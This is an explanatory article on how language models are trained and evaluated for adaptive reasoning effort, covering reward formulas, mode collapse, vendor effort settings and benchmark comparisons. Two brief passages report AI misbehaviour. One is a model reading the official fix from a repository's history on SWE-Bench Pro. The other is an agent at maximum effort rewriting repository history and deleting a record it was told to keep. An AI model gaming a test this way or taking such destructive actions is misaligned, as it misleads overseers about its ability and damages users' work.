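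Training can make a model's quick first answers more useful. In *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) study tasks such as trip planning, in which a usable partial plan now may be worth more than a complete one later. They score models on how effectively a solution improves as the model uses more reasoning tokens, so a model can't score well if it produces nothing useful until the end. They improved the intermediate solutions in several model families by having models learn from comparisons of their own reasoning.

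Asking makes more sense before a long job, when 20 seconds is little compared with the work to come. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London, and the assistant first confirms the dates, a budget and a 24-hour deadline. Both companies discourage needless queries for ordinary questions. Asking what the task means can be worthwhile even when it's clear how fast the user wants an answer.

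An assistant that remembers a user's preference doesn't have to keep asking. Horvitz included memory and continued learning among the twelve principles, and LookOut could keep refining its estimates by watching which emails led a user to open the calendar. LookOut also let users set the thresholds. For thinking time, a remembered preference should change the assistant's starting estimate but not decide the matter alone. If only 5 percent of a user's questions have high stakes, the assistant should normally answer directly. But it should think first when a message contains a detail, such as a mention of a contract due for signature, that is more than about 3.3 times as common in high-stakes questions as in the rest.

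*ImplicitMemBench* (2026) includes a test of whether models pick up such a preference unprompted. Early in a conversation, the assistant uses a slow, wordy tool or adds extras, and the user responds with impatience. Later the user returns to the same situation and hints at being in a hurry, without repeating the complaint. To pass, the model must respond to the hint by switching to the lighter tool and giving only the core of the answer. The inference is fairly safe because the user has already complained about that situation. Applying the same lesson from market reports to medical questions would be much less safe.

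Users should also be able to see and correct what the assistant has concluded about them. Someone the assistant has classed as impatient may get worse answers than a colleague who asks the same thing, and would otherwise have no way to find out why. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues, about model behavior in general, that people need to understand how AI is treating them and why.

### When the cues mislead

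An assistant can easily mistake a request for a short answer for a request for a quick one. Someone who writes "In one sentence, can I take these two medicines together?" wants a brief answer, but presumably also a correct one. A model can think for a long time and still reply in one sentence, because users don't have to read its reasoning tokens. OpenAI gave developers separate controls for reasoning and verbosity in GPT-5, with four levels of reasoning and three of verbosity, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Tests of how models react to hurry don't always separate reasoning time from answer length. *ImplicitMemBench* scores the style of the answer and the choice of tool, so a model could pass after thinking for a minute, or fail by adding a useful warning.

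Users may also misjudge the stakes, in which case their wording reflects what they believe they could lose. Suppose half of the high-stakes users in the example don't realize that an error would waste half an hour, so they write "quick question" as often as low-stakes users do. The share of high-stakes users who write the phrase then rises from 10 to 35 percent. They now make up 20 percent of the people who write it, and the average loss from an error among all those people is 408 seconds. The assistant should therefore think before answering, despite the phrase. The phrase stops justifying a direct answer once about 24 percent of high-stakes users write it.

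Sometimes the assistant is more likely than the user to notice a danger, for instance when a casual question about cleaning products involves two that shouldn't be mixed. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives, and thinking longer than the user asked for may look paternalistic. But this user hasn't decided to accept the risk, because they don't know about it. A short warning with the quick answer would let them decide.

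Picking a fast mode looks like stronger evidence than a turn of phrase, because the user has acted on the preference. How much the assistant can infer from the choice depends on what the user believes about the two modes. If a user knows that the fast answer is right 80 percent of the time and the slow one 92 percent, choosing the fast one implies that an error would waste less than 317 seconds of their time. If they instead believe that the fast answer is right 90 percent of the time, the slow one seems to add only two percentage points, and they would sensibly choose the fast one unless an error wasted more than 1,900 seconds. Every user in the example would lose less time than that, including those who would lose half an hour, so the assistant can't tell from the choice which kind of user it has.

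If users rarely discover the fast mode's errors, they will keep choosing it, and a system that learns from the modes they pick will infer that they don't mind errors, even if they do. Showing each mode's likely accuracy on similar questions would make users' choices a better guide to what they want, provided that the model can estimate its accuracy well enough.

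## Training models to choose how long to think

In 2016, Alex Graves of Google DeepMind published adaptive computation time, a method that let a neural network learn how many steps of computation to take on each input before producing an output. Training applied a small penalty for every step, called the "ponder cost", so the network learned to take extra steps only where they improved the result enough to outweigh the penalty.

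Companies now train language models on a similar principle, with reasoning tokens in place of steps. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. How long the model thinks therefore depends on how its trainers score the answers.

### Learning from a group of answers

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), starts with a question whose answer a program can check. The model writes several answers, say eight, and the program scores each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score and usually divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Training makes every token in the above-average answers more likely and every token in the below-average ones less likely.

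If six of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.75, so before the division each right answer counts for +0.25 and each wrong one for −0.75. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, was trained this way on mathematics and code. Raschka explains that its score depended only on the final answer and the format, not on the reasoning text, so the model was free to reason at any length. According to *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026), standard GRPO can even encourage rambling because it averages over the tokens in each answer. Each token in a long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty than each token in a short one, so wrong answers tend to get longer.

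### Charging for length

The simplest remedy is to make a right answer worth less the longer it takes. One version multiplies the score by a number slightly below 1 for every reasoning token:

reward = *γ*^*K* × (1 if right, 0 if wrong)

Here *K* is the number of reasoning tokens. If *γ* is 0.9999, a right answer is worth 0.97 after 300 tokens and 0.74 after 3,000. Kassenaar and colleagues object that this puts the same pressure on the model to reason briefly on every question, though some questions need far more reasoning than others.

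A more flexible penalty depends on how often the model already succeeds. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, trained a model at PayPal to handle simulated shopping conversations, in which it had to call the right tool, such as a product search, with the right details. Their reward was

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − *α* × *s* × *n*

where *n* is the number of sentences of reasoning and *s* is the share of the sampled answers that were right. With *α* at 0.01, ten sentences cost 0.1 on a request the model always gets right, but less than 0.02 on one it gets right one time in six.

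In their main experiment, Ge and colleagues then paired better-scoring answers with worse-scoring ones and trained the model to prefer the better answer in each pair. They always kept the pair with the widest gap in reward and kept others at random, with a probability that fell quickly as the gap narrowed. At their main setting, a pair whose gap was 0.1 narrower than the widest had a 37 percent chance of being kept. The model therefore learned mostly from pairs with a wide gap, such as a right answer without reasoning and a wrong answer with a lot of reasoning.

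A score for correctness minus a penalty for length has the same form as the stopping rule, with *α* × *s* as the time cost. But this formula penalizes each second more when a question is easy, even though the wait is no worse for the user. When the model gets every answer wrong, the penalty disappears and all the rewards are zero, so training does nothing to make the model give up sooner.

### Training a model to obey an effort level

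Instead of fixing one charge for everything, trainers can teach a model to follow an instruction about length. If the prompt states a token budget, a suitable reward is

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − *λ* × |tokens used − tokens requested|

If *λ* is 0.0002, a correct answer that uses 3,000 tokens when 1,000 were requested gets a reward of 0.6. The penalty is the same for stopping 500 tokens early as for running 500 over, so the model learns to match the requested length but not necessarily to use tokens efficiently.

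Trainers can teach a model named effort levels by putting the level in the prompt and subtracting a larger penalty per token at lower levels. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and 3,000 reasoning tokens raise the chance of a right answer from 80 to 92 percent. Answering directly gives an average reward of 0.80 at either level. If the low-effort penalty is 0.0001 per token, reasoning first gives 0.92 − 0.30 = 0.62. If the high-effort penalty is a tenth as large, it gives 0.89. Over many questions, the model learns to skip reasoning like this when the prompt sets effort to low and to do it when effort is set to high.

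According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of large open models, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for its effort modes, each with a different length penalty and maximum context. It then combined the specialists by distillation, which trains a single model to imitate several teachers. The finished models have one mode without thinking and two with it, Think High and Think Max. DeepSeek also begins the Think Max prompt with an instruction to use "Absolute maximum" effort "with no shortcuts permitted" and to write out every step and every rejected idea.

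### Letting the first token decide

An effort level still comes from outside the model. To let the model choose for itself, researchers have it start its response with a token that commits it to a way of answering, and they train that choice along with everything else.

Kassenaar and colleagues added an instruction to each mathematics problem telling the model to begin its response with one of three words. NoThink means answering as quickly as possible, Short means brief reasoning, and Long means reasoning without a limit. With *L* as the number of tokens after that word, the rewards were

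| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right, NoThink | 1.3 × 0.99984^*L* |
| Right, Short | 1.2 × 0.99994^*L* |
| Right, Long | 1.0 |
| Wrong | 0 |
| No mode word | −0.5 |

For a correct answer, NoThink gives the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, where NoThink and Short both give 1.14. Short then gives the highest reward until about 3,000 tokens, where its reward falls to the level of Long's. The model should therefore do well by choosing NoThink for problems it can solve in a few hundred tokens and Long for those that take many thousands.

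### How training collapses into one habit

In practice, models trained like this tend to pick the same mode for every question. Suppose a model answers two questions eight times each, four times with 2,000 reasoning tokens and four times directly. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and using reasoning subtracts 0.1. All eight answers to the easy question are correct, but only the four with reasoning are correct on the hard one.

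| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for each answer with thinking | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reward for each direct answer | 1.0 | 0 |
| Group average | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Push toward thinking | −0.05 | +0.45 |
| The same push after dividing by the standard deviation | −1 | +1 |

Thinking loses a tenth of a point on the easy question, while skipping it on the hard question loses nearly the whole reward. GRPO's division makes these two differences count equally in training. If two-thirds of the training questions are easy, updates toward answering directly then outnumber updates toward thinking two to one, and a model that cannot yet tell easy questions from hard ones will drift toward never thinking. Kassenaar and colleagues left out the division for this reason. Without it, a hard question has nine times as much effect as an easy one, so the same model would drift toward always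 thinking unless more than 90 percent of the questions were easy.

Once the drift has gone far enough, it is hard to reverse. If the model answers directly 95 percent of the time, about two-thirds of its groups of eight answers will contain no thinking. On a hard question, all eight answers in such a group are wrong and score zero, so the group provides no evidence that thinking would have worked. A model that starts out thinking 99 percent of the time has the opposite problem, because more than nine in ten of its groups contain no direct answers.

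In *AdaThinking-E*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) saw the first kind of collapse when they applied GRPO to a model that answers questions about documents. The model soon answered every question, however complex, without thinking. They attribute this to how GRPO divides a reward among an answer's tokens, which gives each token of a short answer a larger share. Another likely cause is that many of their questions only require finding a phrase on a page, which thinking does little to help.

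The full method used by Ge and colleagues included an extra term that trained the model to reproduce the preferred answers directly. When they removed that term, the model thought on 100 percent of requests and got only 64 percent of its tool calls right.

An earlier attempt by Kassenaar and colleagues failed on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They offered two modes, Short and Long, and in every configuration the model settled on one of them within 30 to 50 training steps. The choice had nothing useful to depend on, because correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty and extra tokens didn't help with the puzzles the model failed. The model also wrote about 1,000 tokens after either label, so the labels no longer distinguished short thinking from long.

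### Keeping both modes alive

After the Countdown failure, Kassenaar and colleagues set a token limit for each brief mode. During training, they marked NoThink answers wrong if they exceeded 1,024 tokens and Short answers wrong if they exceeded 3,000. The model could no longer choose Short and then reason at length, so Long kept a clear advantage on problems that needed longer reasoning.

They also made sure the model tried every mode. For the first 45 of 90 training steps, they forced two of the eight answers into each mode and let the model choose the mode for the other two. A balancing term then favored right answers in modes the model was using less than a third of the time and penalized wrong answers in modes it was using more. Wrong answers in Long were exempt, since the hardest problems belonged there.

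In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare the two modes throughout training. Their method, root-token policy optimization, always generates eight answers with thinking and eight without, and rewards each mode by how many of its eight answers were right. It changes only the probability of the first token, which selects the mode and in most of their models is either one line break or two. It uses the rest of each answer only to judge which choice worked.

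Kim and colleagues meant to favor direct answers slightly by multiplying the reward for them by 1 + 1/16. But they then standardize the rewards separately for each mode, across all the questions in a batch, which cancels any constant multiplier. The formulas as written therefore don't penalize thinking.

AdaThinking-E gives the first token its own reward, based on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is 1 when the two modes are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain to pick one. Early in training, the reward is higher when entropy is high, so the model tries both modes on each question. The emphasis gradually shifts, reaching its halfway point 40 percent of the way through a typical run, and from then on the reward increasingly favors low entropy. All later tokens get a separate reward for a correct answer in the right format.

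The first token's reward also depends on which mode did better on the question. This comparison can be unreliable when a mode has few samples. In one example, the model gets 13 of 15 answers right with thinking, and its only direct answer is also right. A simple comparison would favor answering directly, 100 percent to 87, based on a single try. AdaThinking-E therefore reinforces the model's existing preference when that preference is strong and both modes are accurate.

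Wang and colleagues tested the schedule by removing half of it at a time. With the full method, the model scored 26.5 percent on OCR-Reasoning, a hard test of reasoning about text in images. When they rewarded certainty throughout training, the model stopped thinking altogether and scored 18.7 percent. When they rewarded indecision throughout, it scored 23.7 percent and chose poorly when to think. It thought on 76 percent of the questions in ChartQA, an easier test about charts, but on only 48 percent of those in OCR-Reasoning.

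### What the trained models gained

The table compares each trained model with the same or a similar model that always thinks. For the three-mode study, the comparison is with the model before training, and the shares come from the training questions.

| Study and base model | Test | How often it thinks | Tokens per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kassenaar and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500, competition mathematics | 47% Long, 32% Short, 20% NoThink | 2,810, down from 4,743 | 78.2%, down from 79.6% |
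| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OCR-Reasoning | 62% | 88 fewer | 26.5%, up from 26.1% |
| Kim and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Average of three mathematics tests | 45% | 9,202, down from 11,970 | 62.0%, down from 78.6% |
| Ge and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Simulated shopping tool calls | 6% | 88, about 80% fewer | 89.2%, at least as high |

Kassenaar and colleagues have good evidence that their model sorts problems by difficulty. It used Long more and NoThink less at each higher level of MATH-500, although it never saw the level labels in training. Matching its accuracy with a fixed amount of reasoning would take about 27 percent more tokens. The savings carried over to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where the average answer shrank from 1,930 tokens to 459.

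But accuracy on GSM8K fell from 83.1 to 78.1 percent. At 69 tokens a second, the shorter answers save about 21 seconds each and cause one more error in every 20 answers, so they are worthwhile only for users who would lose less than about 7 minutes to an error. On MATH-500, where the percentage saving was smaller, the shorter answers save 28 seconds each and lower accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, which puts the break-even point at about 33 minutes.

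The model from Kim and colleagues used 23 percent fewer tokens but lost nearly 17 points of accuracy. If the original Qwen3-8B thought on the same share of questions in each test, chosen at random, it would score about 87.2 percent on MATH-500, 53.0 on the 2024 AIME (a contest for strong high school students) and 44.2 on the 2025 AIME. The trained model scored 90.5, 52.9 and 42.5, so it chose well on the easiest test and no better than chance on the other two. This comparison slightly understates how well it chose, because training had lowered its accuracy by about a point both with and without thinking. A smaller model, Exaone4-1.2B, beat random choice by four to five points on all three tests, though training had also improved its direct answers.

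Kim and colleagues report that another small model's choices were mostly wasteful rather than harmful. On MATH-500, they count 77 errors from needless thinking and 4 from not thinking. But those numbers are the totals of wrong answers in each mode, so the count is right only if the model could solve every problem in at least one mode. That is hard to believe, and one of their own examples is a problem that the model got wrong in both.

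The stronger argument for root-token training is that, for an 8-billion-parameter model, it takes about 2 percent of the computation of AdaptThink, an earlier method that updates every token. AdaptThink gets better results when it uses its full amount of computation. When full training was limited to the same small amount, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 80.8 percent on MATH-500 while thinking on 90 percent of the problems, whereas one version of the root-token model scored 80.4 percent while thinking on 43 percent.

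AdaThinking-E shows the opposite pattern. It chooses well between thinking and not thinking, but the choice has little effect on its accuracy. On OCR-Reasoning, it is about two points more accurate than it would be if it chose by coin toss. On ChartQA, it scores 89.1 percent while thinking on about a quarter of questions, but always thinking scores 88.5 and never thinking 88.4, so there was little to gain from any policy. On DocVQA, which mostly asks for facts printed in a document, it matches the 96.3 percent it would score by never thinking, while always thinking lowers accuracy to 95.1 percent.

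The shopping model thinks on only 6 percent of requests and writes about 15 reasoning tokens when it does, for an average of 0.94 per response. This is close to the never-thinking collapse, but here it works. Turning off thinking in the untrained model gave substantially lower accuracy, so training had taught the model to choose tools well without reasoning first.

How often the model thinks also depends heavily on *α*, a constant that the trainers set and users never see. Ge and colleagues tried a version of their method based on groups instead of pairs. Lowering *α* from 0.005 to 0.001 raised the share of requests on which that model thought from 4 percent to 94 percent, while its accuracy fell from 88 percent to 73 percent.

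### What developers disclose about released models

Companies publish their models' effort settings more readily than the training rewards behind them. Armin Ronacher, a software developer, explains that the setting for gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open models, is a phrase in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low", and that the models learn in training how to respond to it. Weeks after gpt-oss came out, *ThinkDial* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) offered an open recipe for similar modes, giving as its reason that open-source developers had largely failed to achieve them.

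DeepSeek has disclosed more than most developers about how it trains models to use different levels of effort. Its V4 report describes separate length penalties and context limits for each mode, but its account of effort training gives no formula or penalty sizes. Prompts reproduced in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) show that a later model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, uses a finer scale. It takes its effort as a number from 1 to 100, with a note that higher values mean more thorough reasoning. Developers may see only a few named steps on that scale. For example, Tinfoil, which hosts open models, accepts five settings for the model, from "none" to "max".

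Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, always uses reasoning. Moonshot AI's developer page *Reasoning Effort* lists low, high and max effort settings. The default is max, so developers who don't change it get the slowest option.

Inkling has the most finely graded control. Thinking Machines, the company led by Mira Murati, released it as its first model on July 15, 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Developers can set its effort to any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and the default is 0.9. Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort* says that a higher value does not guarantee that a given response will be longer or better, and that 0 discourages reasoning but doesn't prevent it. This is what one would expect of behavior learned from rewards, since training only makes that behavior more or less likely.

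In its announcement, Thinking Machines reports that Inkling matches Nemotron 3 Ultra, a rival open model, on a programming test while using a third of the tokens. The company also describes separate rewards for calibrated confidence and for saying "I don't know" when an answer is unlikely to be right.

### Rewards without a user

The four studies reward right answers, and three of them also favor short ones in some way. None includes anything about the person waiting, but the rewards still imply how long a wait is as bad as an error. In Ada-RS, with *α* at 0.01, a wrong answer to an easy request is as bad as 100 sentences of reasoning. If a sentence is about 20 tokens and the model writes 69 tokens a second, that is 29 seconds of waiting. This may be about right for a shopper who can see that the assistant has searched for the wrong shoes, but it would be far too low for a wrong refund.

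The three-mode reward also implies a trade-off between accuracy and speed. Suppose the quick answer to the earlier question, which is right 80 percent of the time, uses 256 tokens. A right NoThink answer then gets a reward of 1.25, so NoThink averages 1.00, while Long, which is right 92 percent of the time, averages 0.92. Training would favor the quick answer even if an error wasted half an hour, when thinking is clearly worth the wait. Kassenaar and colleagues used these rewards for the first 60 steps and then gave a reward of 1 for any right answer. In that final phase, the reward would favor the slow answer even for a user who would lose only a minute to an error.

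Effort levels come closer to taking the user's needs into account. In the stopping rule, the best time to stop depends only on the ratio between the harm of waiting longer and the harm of an error, so a single effort level can reflect both. A model trained to follow effort levels could serve users in a hurry and users who want more care equally well, but only if something set the level for each request.

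All four studies make special rules for questions the model usually gets wrong. AdaThinking-E steers the model toward thinking when both modes mostly fail. Ada-RS removes the length penalty when no answer is right, and Kassenaar and colleagues exempt failed Long answers from their balancing penalty. Kim and colleagues drop questions that thinking solves less than a quarter of the time. These choices help keep the model attempting hard problems, but they do little to teach it that some problems aren't worth a long wait.

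The choice of tasks also limits the findings. Two of the four studies train only on mathematics, which suits this research because a program can check the answers. Kim and colleagues tested whether the trained behavior carries over to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Qwen3-8B scored 58.8 percent when it always thought. After the first stage of training, on examples with and without thinking, it thought on half the questions and scored 31.1 percent. Root-token training then raised its score to 55.4 percent, with thinking on two-thirds of the questions. Kim and colleagues advise developers to adjust the threshold for thinking to each kind of task. Everyday requests for advice or a better-worded email have no answer key, so none of these rewards would apply without some other way to judge quality.

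Ge and colleagues, the only one of the four groups to train on something like a commercial service, acknowledge that a model can make a correct tool call without satisfying the customer. They suggest measuring whether people reach their goals.

A reward that accounts for the user would not be hard to write. It could be minus the total time the user loses to waiting and errors. For someone who would lose a minute to an error, the quick answer in the example then scores −14 on average and the slow one about −45. For someone who would lose half an hour, they score −362 and −184. Training on the same question would therefore push the first token in opposite directions for these two users, and the model could learn which words in a prompt go with which kind of user. It is harder to find training prompts where the time a user would lose to an error is known. Simulated users are one source, since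 whoever writes them can set that time. Ge and colleagues had eight types of simulated shopper in their data, but their formula subtracted the same amount per sentence of reasoning for all eight.

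## Tests of whether more thinking improves the answer

Researchers can test whether extra thinking helps by giving a model the same task at several effort levels and changing nothing else. In such experiments from 2026, higher effort usually raised the average score. But the models were poor at predicting which of their answers more thinking would improve, and adaptive thinking depends on that prediction.

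### Eight models on four tests

The broadest experiment is in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, which is also the source of the self-routing prompt described earlier. Sun and colleagues tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and four open models. On two of the tests, the 30 problems of AIME 2026 and the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, the models give a single answer to each question. On the other two, they work as agents, taking many steps on a computer. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software, 44 of which the researchers used.

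The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models at low effort, high effort and the highest level tested (xhigh for GPT-5.6, max for Kimi K3).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 75.7 / 94.7 / 96.7 | 96.7 / 99.7 / 99.7 | 65.7 / 89.0 / 90.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.8 / 88.9 / 90.0 | 91.0 / 92.3 / 93.1 | 84.2 / 91.5 / 94.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4 / 62.9 / 70.8 | 76.4 / 85.4 / 82.0 | 77.5 / 80.9 / 73.0 |
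| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 47.7 / 52.3 / 56.8 | 59.1 / 61.4 / 59.1 | 54.5 / 52.3 / 70.5 |

Luna improved with each increase in effort on every test. On the two single-answer tests, most of the improvement came between low and high effort. Scores on the agent tasks rose less consistently, and Kimi K3 did worse on Terminal-Bench at max effort than at low. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.3 percent on AIME at low effort but 79.7 percent with reasoning switched off, perhaps because a model without reasoning tokens can still work through the problem in its visible answer.

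The last row is labelled "corrected" because in the original SWE-Bench Pro, the stored history of each piece of software can contain the official repair. Sol read that repair on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at xhigh, while its score rose from 61.4 to 77.3 percent. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked most internet access, Sol scored 59.1 percent at both levels. With only 44 tasks, the test could have missed a modest real benefit, but most of Sol's apparent gain from effort seems to have come from reading the official repair more often.

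### Effort and unverifiable references

In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) tested a more everyday request on a larger sample. They gave GPT-5.5 the title, abstract and publication details of each of 1,000 scientific papers and asked for 20 relevant references per paper, without access to search. They then looked for every reference in bibliographic databases.

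At low effort, 78.3 percent of the references could be verified, compared with 84.8 percent at high effort. The model wrote only one list per paper at each level, but random variation between runs mostly averages out over 1,000 papers, and the gain is very likely between 5.8 and 7.3 percentage points. That is about 1.3 more verifiable references in each list of 20. If a user spends five minutes searching for each reference that can't be found, high effort saves time if it adds less than about six and a half minutes to the wait.

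Verification here means only that a matching publication was found. A real paper can still be irrelevant, and at high effort the model may have shifted toward famous papers, which are easier to match.

The study also compared OpenAI's summaries of the model's reasoning. Their median length grew from 74 words to 248, and they became more cautious and described more checking. Yet among lists written at the same effort level, those with more cautious summaries didn't consistently have more verifiable references, so a summary that describes checks isn't a sign that the list is reliable. The checking could still be useful, because difficult papers may prompt both more caution and more mistakes.

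### Where higher effort does not help

*CaveBench* (2026) asks models to work out what is happening inside a physical apparatus from images. On the same 200 questions, raising effort from low to high increased the accuracy of Sol, an OpenAI model, from 59.5 to 74.0 percent but reduced a Gemini model's accuracy from 15.5 to 8.0 percent. The researchers suggest that with more effort, a model can attend to more details in an image without interpreting them correctly, and that these errors then affect its later reasoning.

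In *LOLPlay* (2026), models play the video game League of Legends, which continues while they think. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low effort, 9 at medium and 6 at high, while its response time more than doubled. The delay is an obvious possible cause of the drop, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of any change in the quality of the decisions.

The model's generation may matter too. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Some tests, like Saxton's small experiment, are too easy to show any gain. On two software tasks in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got the same score at all five effort levels, but it already had full marks at the default level on the parts that measured its work.

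### Losses that may be chance

A model's total score can rise with more effort even if it fails some tasks it solved at lower effort. When Sun and colleagues raised Sol's effort from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. All eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest.

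Those eight losses don't show that overthinking did harm, because the researchers ran each agent task only once per level, and an agent's results can vary between runs. If an agent has an 80 percent chance of completing a task at either level, it will pass at the lower level and fail at the higher one 16 percent of the time. Across 89 such tasks, chance alone would produce about 14 losses. Eight losses against five gains isn't strong evidence of harm either, since 13 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly more than half the time. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the losses occur at rates comparable to chance, and they call them observed reversals.

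Thinking Machines' Inkling attempted each of the 198 GPQA questions four times at each effort level, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. Going from low to medium effort, the model gained 21 questions and lost 5. Even those five losses could be luck. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that only guesses will solve 68 percent of them by this standard, and will solve a given question at one level but not the next about 22 percent of the time. Guessing on 23 questions would produce about five losses on average.

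The researchers also analyzed existing results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per task at each effort level. A task counted as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Each of the five models still lost at least one task at every step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 going from high to xhigh. Requiring four failures makes it less likely that a task was lost because of one unlucky run, but a task with a one-in-four chance of success on each run could still be lost by chance, as a guessed question could.

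Some individual failures have a visible cause. One Terminal-Bench task requires an agent to remove sensitive material from a software repository. GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort. At maximum effort it did more checking, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record it was supposed to keep. It would take many more runs to establish whether higher effort makes such mistakes more common. For the user, who gets a single run, a higher setting improves the odds of success on most tests, but it can still fail where the lower setting would have passed.

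### Paying more for the same result

The evidence on cost is firmer. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though that is the extreme case. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost for such tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. In the DeepSWE runs, the average cost rose with each increase in effort for all five models.

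Longer reasoning is only part of the expense. Sol's calls to the model rose from about 15 per task to 28, and each call processes the growing record of the agent's work so far. The charge for that input rose from $0.17 to $0.60. Much of the additional activity is checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both ends of the scale, checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the effort setting behaves more like a multiplier on computation than like an upper limit. If so, a user who leaves it on high because some questions are hard also spends more money and waits longer on the easy ones.

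Switching reasoning off doesn't reliably save money either. On one set of tasks that Luna solved at every reasoning level, it averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and running it without reasoning cost more than four times as much. An agent that doesn't plan may need more steps to finish the same task.

### Choosing the level in advance

Since no single level was best for every task, Sun and colleagues tested ways of choosing one for each task. They compared self-routing, where the model picks its own level, with random choice and with an ideal chooser that used hindsight to pick the lowest level that had succeeded, or the lowest available if none had.

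Self-routing had no consistent advantage over random choice. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Kimi K3 solved 79.5 percent of tasks under either method, and self-routing cost 3.1 percent less. A small saving on 44 tasks is weak evidence that the model could identify which tasks needed more thought.

The ideal chooser, which picks the best effort level in hindsight, did much better, but its score overstates what any real method could achieve. Suppose a model completes a task half the time regardless of effort. If it runs once at each of four effort levels, the ideal chooser will have a successful run to pick 94 percent of the time, although nothing in the task could have shown which run would succeed. Some of the gap between self-routing and the ideal chooser is therefore luck, which a model could not predict however well it knew its own abilities.

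### Trying low effort first

The researchers got better results from escalation after failure. The model first tries the task at its lowest reasoning level. If the result fails a check, the model starts again at the highest level, and the user pays for both attempts.

Compared with always using the highest level, escalation cut the median cost by 25.3 percent on AIME, 41.5 percent on GPQA and 15.5 percent on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, it raised the success rate for all eight models. Sol's rate rose from 83.0 to 88.6 percent while its cost fell 17.4 percent, and Kimi K3's rose from 73.0 to 84.3 percent while its cost fell 30.5 percent. Four other models cost more with escalation than at the highest level, DeepSeek V4 Flash by 88 percent. Putting a price on the user's waiting time made escalation look better for seven of the eight.

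Escalation always solved at least as many tasks as the highest effort level, but the researchers' method guaranteed this. They combined existing runs and assumed a perfect check, so escalation got credit for every task that either level had solved. For Kimi K3, the comparison also favors escalation because max was the model's worst setting on Terminal-Bench, where high effort alone solved 80.9 percent of tasks.

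A second attempt helps even when effort stays the same. To separate the effect of retrying from the effect of changing effort, Sun and colleagues used the repeated DeepSWE runs to compare three kinds of retry. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | Xhigh, then xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
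| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

Two tries at xhigh solved the most tasks for every model, so escalation gives up some solved tasks to save money. Starting at xhigh instead of low costs about 87 cents for each extra task solved with Luna, but about $127 with Claude Sonnet 5. Luna solves almost none of these tasks at low effort, so its cheap first attempt is nearly always wasted.

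### Why escalation needs a reliable check

For the earlier question, the 2-second answer is right 80 percent of the time and the 40-second answer is right 92 percent of the time. Suppose the slow answer corrects 60 percent of the quick answer's errors and never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If a perfect check escalates only the wrong quick answers, accuracy is still 92 percent, but the average wait is 10 seconds instead of 40.

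If the check misses half of the wrong answers, accuracy drops to 86 percent. A user who would lose half an hour to an error then loses an average of 258 seconds per question with escalation, counting waits and errors, compared with 184 if the assistant always thinks. The check has to catch about 86 percent of the errors before escalation is better for this user. A check that also rejects right answers would have to catch even more, because each false alarm adds 40 seconds.

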